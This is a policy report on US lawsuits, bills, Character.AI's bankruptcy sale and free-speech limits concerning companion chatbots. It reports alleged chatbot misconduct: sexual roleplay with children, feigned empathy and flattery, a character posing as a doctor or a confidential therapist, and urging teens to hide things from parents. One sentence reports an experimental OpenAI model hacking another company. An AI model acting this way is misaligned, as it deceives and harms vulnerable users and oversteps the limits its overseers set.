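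As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published findings from the orders or sued any of the recipients over companion chatbots. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. The FTC can use the answers to the new orders in an investigation before publishing a report, but so far the states have done most of the enforcement.

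### Joint letters and the first state suits

On 25 August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned twelve named recipients about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists Chai, Luka and Nomi among the recipients, along with Google, Meta and OpenAI. The attorneys general cited internal Meta documents that allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children".

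A second letter, in December 2025, dealt more directly with mental health. The attorneys general asked developers to adopt policies against replies that encourage delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, describes the letter as a demand for "more quality control and other safeguards". Joanna Forster, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, called the letter "seminal" because it showed that more than 40 states expected companies to fix the problem.

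Neither letter created a legal duty, but a company warned by most of the country's attorneys general can hardly argue later that it was unaware of the risk. That could weaken its defense in negligence suits and in the states' own cases.

Utah had already sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its chatbot, My AI. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Bloomberg Government reported that Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. His suit relies on privacy law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and also names the company's founders.

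Kentucky's privacy claim adds a theory that the families' suits had given little emphasis. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), the state alleges that Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. To win this claim, Kentucky needs to prove what the company collected and disclosed, but not that any child became ill.

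On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action under professional licensing law, alleging that a Character.AI character had presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a later court filing by the states. If the board succeeds, states may be able to use existing licensing laws against some chatbots. Character.AI could argue that a fictional doctor is not practising medicine, but that argument would be weaker if the character gave a user medical advice about a real illness.

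On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). According to its outside lawyers, Keller Postman (2026), the state also alleges that ChatGPT is designed to mimic empathy and human characteristics to encourage users to share more and engage more deeply.

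The alleged suppression of warnings may be the most damaging claim, because it would show that OpenAI knew its public statements were misleading. Florida will need internal documents or witnesses to prove it. Some research already supports the claim about empathy, but Florida would still have to show that users' attachment to ChatGPT led to substantial injury.

### The eight suits of 14 October 2026

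On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol.

Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The state's petition cites lawsuits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide or told a teenager that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Those allegations are not evidence, so Iowa will have to obtain the chat logs or other proof.

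Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, alleged that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT is "a safe tool that puts safety first" (*Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, announcement carried by KVSH radio, 2026). He also alleged that the company designed it to be overly agreeable and to feign compassion. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

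Some statements at the press conference went further than the evidence. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said there were "no guardrails for conversations about suicides, school shootings or self-harm" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). But ChatGPT has safeguards, and GPT-5.5 was among the safer products that Liao and colleagues tested. The states have a better case if they argue that the safeguards fail too often and that OpenAI's claims hide this.

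The remedies vary by state. The table follows Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

| State | Penalty sought for each violation | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 | Refunds, deletion of residents' data, age checks before collecting sensitive data, and a halt to new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify the safeguards |
| Nebraska | $50,000 under its law on online design for children | The state also relies on that law's duties on age, parental controls and harmful features |
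| Idaho | $5,000 | No testing or deployment of advanced models outside secure environments, with independent checks and incident reports |

As with California's SB 243, the penalties depend on how a judge counts violations. For one misleading advertisement that reached 10,000 households in Iowa, the maximum would be $40,000 if the judge counted one violation and $400 million if the judge counted one per household.

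Nebraska's online design law gives the state an advantage over states that rely only on general consumer-protection statutes. Nebraska can argue that a missing safeguard breaks a specific rule, even if OpenAI never made a misleading claim about that safeguard.

The requests to restrict model testing follow a July 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They have little to do with companionship. Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers about the incident (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI can argue that a law against misleading consumers does not let a state judge supervise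 its research. The states would have to connect the tests to something OpenAI told consumers or to a likely injury.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Levy reported the company's claims that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are only a partial answer because they contain little information about the small group that accounts for most emotional use.

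OpenAI may have a stronger defence based on timing. Fortune noted that the incidents in the complaints may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A judge who thought that version had solved the problem would have less reason to order changes, though OpenAI could still owe penalties for earlier violations. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

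OpenAI also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The states' recent settlement with Meta is a model for negotiating with a single company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures, which ended a trial over teenagers' social media use and resolved claims by nearly every state. Such a settlement can change a product without a court deciding whether the company broke the law.

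Private law firms help the states take on a company of OpenAI's size. Florida hired Keller Postman, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked in *Retention of Special Counsel* for permission to hire a firm on a contingent fee, meaning the firm's pay depends on the result. A contingent fee lets a small office bring an expensive case at little risk to taxpayers. It may also give the lawyers a reason to prefer money over changes to the product, unless the attorney general keeps control of any settlement.

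### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets under a judge's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

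In its bankruptcy application, the company also cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny. The lawsuits were therefore part of the explanation, but the filing does not show that they would have ruined a profitable business. Running a language model for millions of users is expensive. The company had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025, which probably drove away some of its most active users.

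Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Because the licence was non-exclusive, the company could still sell the app to someone else.

### What bankruptcy does to private and state claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. A family with an unresolved claim has to file it in the bankruptcy case. The company's money goes first to lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, and the family shares what is left with the other ordinary creditors. If $30 million remains to pay $300 million of valid claims, each creditor receives 10% of its claim, so a family owed $10 million gets $1 million unless insurance covers more.

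The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so families with unsettled claims can usually still sue the founders or Google. In a 2024 decision on Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, the Supreme Court also barred bankruptcy plans from freeing such defendants from liability without the claimants' consent.

Bankruptcy law restricts states less than families because it lets governments continue suits that enforce public safety and consumer-protection laws. Kentucky can generally go on seeking a ruling, an order to change the product and a decision on penalties, but it cannot collect the money outside the bankruptcy. If the case became a Chapter 7 liquidation, most penalties would rank behind ordinary creditors' claims.

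The planned sale creates a further problem for both groups. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer on those terms generally does not take on lawsuits over the previous owner's conduct, though it must obey the law from then on, and a child it harms can sue it. But an order requiring Character Technologies to change the app would achieve little once another company ran it, so the states tried to write their demands into the terms of the sale.

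### The states' demands and the dispute over users' chats

On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they expected of any buyer. Their demands, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, included:

- age assurance that does not rely only on the birth date a user gives
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
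- crisis safeguards
- no use of chats to train models beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale

The states had negotiated with the company over similar terms before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement". The states argued that the company's ban on open-ended chats for minors was voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it. They also said that minors could get around the ban and that it did not cover a feature called Stories.

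The company's draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In mid-November the company named an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The $10 million offer put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

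By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They said it covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026), so a buyer could receive a conversation about suicide together with the company's assessment of the user. Duncan (2026) warned in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

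The states treated the company's privacy promises much as they treat safety claims. They quoted its privacy policy as telling users that the company did not sell personal information. According to Jones, they also cited a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A user who believes that promise may disclose something she would otherwise have kept to herself, though the company can reply that a character's line is fiction.

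Bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly when a company has promised not to transfer it. Before approving a sale that would break such a promise, a judge must have an independent privacy ombudsman appointed and consider whether the sale would violate other laws. Bot Mutiny argues that this protection might not apply to Character.AI because its policy allowed transfers. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog still appointed an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November.

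### The result of the auction

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was in cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at about $1 billion in 2023.

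According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using them. The company denied selling data to a data buyer and said the new owner would maintain its safety and privacy standards.

Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it protects only minors the company can identify. The states believe the company probably classified many children as adults, because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. Smirks and Pangs could therefore now own the chats of a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date. The exclusion also does not protect an adult who told a "therapist" character about a suicide attempt.

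The sale includes the AI models, which the company may have trained on minors' chats. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not remove their influence from the models, and wants the court to halt the sale of the chats and the models until it knows how the company built the models. The FTC has made companies destroy models before. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data its Kurbo app had improperly collected from children under 13. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built with biometric data.

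Destroying the models would remove any benefit the company gained from unlawful data, but also much of what the buyer is paying for, leaving less money for creditors, who may include injured users. A judge could instead require the buyer to retrain the models or filter out identifiable data, although it is hard to verify that a model no longer retains information from the data it was trained on.

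As of 5 December, Shannon had not approved either sale. He had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs withdraws, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app. If no sale goes through and the company shuts the app down, users will lose characters that some of them have talked with for years.

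## October 2025 to late 2026: Congress, preemption and free speech

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on companion chatbots, although the House of Representatives and two Senate committees had approved bills. President Donald Trump and some members of Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI, except on child safety. State and federal laws must satisfy the First Amendment, and courts disagree about how it applies to online rules for minors.

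### The duty each bill would create

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest of the main bills. According to Ambrose, it would ban minors from AI companions and require providers to verify users' ages. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that the bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and make it a crime to offer children sexually explicit chatbot content. As introduced, the bill defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. OpenAI could therefore argue, as it could in New York, that it did not design ChatGPT for that purpose.

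The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It would settle nationally whether a chatbot is a product, which Judge Anne Conway decided only in part in the *Garcia* case. It would also protect adults, but families would still have to prove a defect and causation, and Congress cannot remove a provider's First Amendment defence by statute.

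Two later bills list specific safeguards for children. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 in July (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The table adds the KIDS Act, which is the House's child-safety package, and two bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August.

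| Bill | Main duties of a provider | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Verify ages and keep minors off AI companions | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Compensate people harmed by a defective AI product | Introduced, September 2025 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Assess risks before release; not imitate emotion to isolate children or foster dependence; alert parents to imminent danger; pay for yearly independent audits | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
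| CHAT Act 2.0 | Verify ages; prevent romance and emotional manipulation with minors; refer suicidal minors to help and tell their parents; set usage limits | Introduced, July 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Get parents' consent for minors' accounts; use the most protective settings by default; refer suicidal minors to help | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Not advertise to minors through chatbots; limit manipulative design and the use of minors' data | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, August 2026 |
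| KIDS Act | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; not present it as a licensed professional; refer suicidal users to help | House passed it, June 2026 |

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on any of them. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The SAFE KIDS Act comes closest to the state laws on emotional dependence. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots supports the Act's rule on imitated emotion. But a provider could argue that the ban applies only to providers that intended to isolate children or make them dependent.

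The CHAT Act 2.0 would forbid AI from giving minors crisis counselling. Providers might respond, as they might to Connecticut's law, by ending the conversation as soon as a child mentions suicide. The bill sets separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. Ambrose welcomes that change because Husted's original bill would have treated ChatGPT, and even Siri, as companion chatbots.

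The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies mostly on parents. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that parents could limit their child's time on a chatbot and turn off notifications and rewards. Providers would have to give a suicidal child a crisis referral, but they would have to notify a parent only if the child's account were linked to a family account.

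Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell disagreed over how long the Youth AI Privacy Act should let a chatbot remember a child's conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language, while Cantwell thought unlimited memory was risky. In the British trial, memory made little difference to attachment, so privacy is the better reason for a limit. The committee also removed the bill's private right of action, so families could not sue under it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

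### The House package

The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. Its chatbot rules are much lighter than the GUARD Act's. Besides imposing the duties in the table, the package exempts shopping assistants on retail sites and requires the FTC to publish advice on using chatbots responsibly, according to Ambrose.

The package also contains a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill aimed mainly at social media. The Senate version would give platforms a duty of care to take reasonable steps against harm from their design features. The House left that duty out, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports.

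Supporters say the package sets a minimum and lets states go further. It "omits language preempting state artificial intelligence laws", according to POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Yet 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Both views can be partly right, because if a federal law preserves "stronger" state rules, a judge has to decide which rules are stronger and which are merely different. For example, a state rule that requires a chatbot to end a conversation about suicide might conflict with a federal rule that requires it to continue and offer help.

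### Trump's executive order

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to block state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify which of those laws are burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. The order cannot preempt a state law by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that.

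In the order, Trump told his advisers to propose a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but spare lawful "child safety protections". This exception applies only to the proposed statute. It does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law, though such a suit would be politically awkward.

States largely ignored the warning. Six months later, they were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). All ten new companion laws came after the order.

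The White House then negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn over a deal that would preempt some state AI laws in return for White House support for KOSA, age verification and a bill on deepfakes, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Officials disagreed about how many state laws to preempt, and children's advocates were uneasy about preempting any. Such a deal could give children new federal protections while removing existing state protections for adults, though supporters of a national law argue that companies need one clear set of rules.

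### What a child-safety exception would leave out

The order does not define child safety. The table is based on the assumption that Congress preempts state laws written specifically for AI but exempts those that protect children.

| State duty | Would the exception save it? |
|---|---|
| Connecticut's ban on offering minors risky companions; limits on guilt messages and rewards in Colorado, Oregon and Washington; default time limits in Adam's Law | Yes, because these rules protect only minors |
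| Age estimation | Probably, although adults have to go through it too |
| Crisis protocols for every user, as in New York and California | For minors, probably; for adults, no |
| Reminders to adults that a chatbot is AI | No |
| Limits on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Utah | Not for adult patients |
| Negligence, product liability and general consumer-protection law | They may not need it, because legislatures and courts did not write them specifically for AI |

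New York and Rhode Island could lose the most because their companion laws contain no special rules for minors. A judge might keep the laws in force only for minors. A provider that wanted to do only what the law required would then have to identify minors, and it would sometimes mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

The exception also leaves out harms to adults such as Zane Shamblin, Jonathan Gavalas and Stein-Erik Soelberg. Their families would keep their negligence claims, but states could no longer require the safeguards that might prevent similar deaths.

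### The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt some state laws for three years. The preemption would cover laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on how companies use or deploy one, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office gave the example of a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

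Most companion laws should survive this test because they require notices and crisis protocols, which concern how a company offers a chatbot to the public. It is less clear whether Adam's Law would survive, because it requires a risk assessment before release and reasonable measures against excessive praise, which a provider may be able to prevent only by retraining its model. California could answer that the law also applies to an app company that licenses someone else's model and doesn't develop one.

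Critics expect the freeze to apply more broadly than its wording suggests. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Obernolte and Trahan described the text as a discussion draft and asked for comments before introducing a bill.

A separate Senate plan could affect companion laws more. In September, senators including Cruz were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty would concern catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not published a text. If the bill overrode every state AI law, it would replace state rules on suicide and dependence with a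 rule on catastrophic risks.

### How courts test a law that affects speech

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. A law that burdens speech without targeting its content usually faces intermediate scrutiny. The law must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. If a law does not affect speech, the First Amendment does not apply.

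In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. The Court left open whether this applies to a feed that only responds to users' behaviour. It did not rule on chatbots, and *Garcia* left open whether their replies are speech. If courts decide the replies are not speech, states could limit them fairly freely. Requiring notices and age checks would still raise First Amendment questions, because notices make a company speak and age checks burden people who want to use the service.

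*Moody* also made it harder to strike down an entire law before a state enforces it, because the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Such challenges can take years. In June 2026, five years after first blocking the Florida law at issue in *Moody*, a federal judge refused to rule for either side without a trial, Masnick and Gellis report on the blog Techdirt.

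Someone challenging Adam's Law would face the same problem. Its definition could cover a flirtatious character, a homework helper and a grief companion, and a limit may be unconstitutional for some of these but not others. A provider could more easily ask a court to block the law only as it applies to its own product.

### Compelled notices

Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to disclose that a losing client might still owe costs. The required disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, and it must not be too burdensome. The notice "You are talking to an AI" should easily meet these requirements. A line of text on a screen is a small burden, though a company could object that hourly reminders interrupt conversations.

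Health warnings are more vulnerable to free speech challenges. In 2025 a federal judge in Colorado blocked a law that required social media companies to show warnings to minors, and the state appealed. The trade group NetChoice has since used the ruling against similar laws elsewhere. In a Minnesota complaint, NetChoice (2026) argues that a state may not make private companies deliver its "preferred message". *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reports an October 2026 challenge to California's warning law. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a similar challenge in New York on 13 November.

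States defending chatbot warnings can cite a 2024 federal appeals court decision that upheld graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. But the evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming, while the trials of chatbots found no average effect on depression or loneliness. A notice that chatbots cause depression would therefore be hard to defend. California's existing notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is a much weaker claim and would be easier to defend.

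### Limits on what a chatbot may tell a minor

Rules against romance, guilt-inducing messages or excessive praise depend on what a chatbot says, so they probably face strict scrutiny if its replies are speech. The leading precedent, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), helps providers. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed correlations and small effects, and the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm.

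States have somewhat better evidence about chatbots, because the British trial and the farewell experiments tested cause and effect. But both enrolled adults, and they showed effects on attachment and conversation length, not injury. A court might also say that parental controls would restrict less speech.

A state's strongest argument for banning guilt messages is that they are commercial speech. The First Amendment gives advertising less protection than other speech and gives misleading advertising none. When a subscription app tells a 14-year-old that it will be lonely if she leaves, it makes a false statement that helps keep a customer. The argument is weaker for praise or romance, which may be what the user came for.

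Narrow rules on sexual content are safer under the First Amendment. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states have been able to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene by the standards for their age, even if adults may see it. A ban on all simulated romance would go further because it would also cover chaste love stories.

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. The CHATBOT Act would require reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. On Minnesota's reasoning, this wording is safer from a free speech challenge than the broader bans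 on encouragement in some state laws. But it might not cover a chatbot that praises a child's suicide plan without explaining how to carry it out. A court might also allow a law to protect children more than adults.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her conversations with clients. The Court treated her words as speech, although Colorado had called them professional treatment. A company could use this reasoning to challenge Illinois's limits on therapeutic conversations with AI. Illinois can answer that its law requires a licensed professional and does not favour one opinion over another.

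### Design rules

A ban on badges for daily logins has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the provider can still say whatever it likes. Limits on memory, notifications and time affect speech more, but they apply regardless of what the conversation is about, so courts would likely apply intermediate scrutiny.

Courts are divided on similar social media rules. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states let California enforce most of a law restricting "addictive" feeds for minors, but blocked a rule on displaying like counts. A Utah judge had earlier blocked a law that combined age checks, parental consent and limits on notifications, according to a complaint by NetChoice (2024). The group has also asked a court to stop an Arkansas law that blocks all notifications during certain hours, and says it won an order against a related law in December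 2025 (NetChoice).

News From The States quotes NetChoice as arguing that design rules control how companies "select, rank, recommend, and display speech". This argument is strongest against rules on feeds, where the order of posts can express an editorial judgment, and weaker against a rule on chatbot badges. Adam's Law is also easier to defend because parents can change its one-hour limit, so the state does not have the final say over how long a child may talk to a chatbot.

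### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to such material, so the law only incidentally burdens adults' right to it. The decision supports age checks for an app that sells erotic role-play.

It gives less support to age checks on a general-purpose chatbot. A 15-year-old has a right to read most of what ChatGPT writes, and checking every user's age burdens much lawful speech. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors would be especially hard to defend because a child could not use one even with a parent's permission. Its supporters would have to show that parental consent and safer settings are not enough.

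Some courts have nevertheless allowed similar laws for social media. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio, which requires parents' consent for users under 16. Masnick and Gellis see the ruling as proof that courts are extending *Free Speech Coalition* beyond pornography. Other courts have blocked such laws, and NetChoice sued in November over a New York law on children's social media feeds (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

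Adam's Law lets a provider skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children, but this option also has a constitutional problem. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a state may not limit adults to reading what is fit for children. A provider could argue that the law pressures it to place similar limits on adults who want a romantic companion or a long conversation. California can reply that the provider can still check ages instead, and that a signal from the user's phone makes this fairly easy.

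### Why companion laws have not reached court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court. Most of these laws take effect in 2027, including those of Colorado, Oregon and Washington on 1 January. Judging by the recent suits over social media warnings, trade groups often sue shortly before a law takes effect, so challenges could come soon.

Companies may also have less reason to sue. New York's and California's first companion laws mostly require notices and crisis protocols, which are popular and cost little to follow. A provider that sued to stop a suicide-prevention rule would risk bad publicity. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the stricter laws are constitutional.

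### Privacy and access

Opponents of age checks argue that a law meant to protect children reduces everyone's privacy. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* calls age verification "surveillance" and predicts that the House package would push platforms to adopt it. Collecting identity documents does create a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which people had sent in to dispute decisions about their age. Ambrose adds that some adults have no government identification and could lose access.

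Supporters can reply that a provider can learn that someone is under 18 without seeing a passport, by estimating age from behaviour or receiving a signal from the phone that reveals only an age group. Providers already hold conversations far more revealing than a birth date, but an identity check can attach a legal name to them, which makes a leak worse. This is a good reason to prefer phone signals, even though they fail when a parent enters the wrong age or a child borrows a device.

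Other critics worry that teenagers will lose useful information. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called the Senate's KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech" because its duty of care would let the government decide which lawful content is dangerous. Ambrose warns that companies afraid of lawsuits might block helpful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Cantwell replies that the duty requires only reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Her answer is more convincing for design features than for conversations, because a cautious company may find it cheaper to avoid a difficult subject than to discuss it well.

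Parental consent creates a similar difficulty. RAND's second survey found that many young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody. The CHATBOT Act would require some of them to tell a parent that they want an account. This might bring help to a lonely child, but it could keep a child who is afraid of her parents from getting an account. Adam's Law has an exception for such children, but it applies only to the law's alerts to parents.

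A coalition led by the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology objected that the Senate committee's bills protect too few people. According to Liu, the coalition said the bills would extend some privacy protections to users under 18 but set no enforceable federal rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for users of all ages.

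## What providers changed, and whether the required safeguards work

Lawsuits and regulators pushed providers to change their products before most of the state companion laws took effect. Many of the changes resemble what the state laws require: notices, break reminders, crisis referrals, age checks and parental controls. Few outsiders have tested whether these measures work. In August 2026, JCOTS reported that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing and that voluntary commitments by social media companies had been largely ineffective.

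### What providers changed

Character.AI's first steps were modest. In December 2024 it announced a reminder for all users after an hour of chatting and a pop-up link to a suicide prevention line, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

Character.AI went much further on 29 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In its statement, the company cited questions from regulators and the press about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". By acting on these questions, the company implied that it no longer expected filters to be enough.

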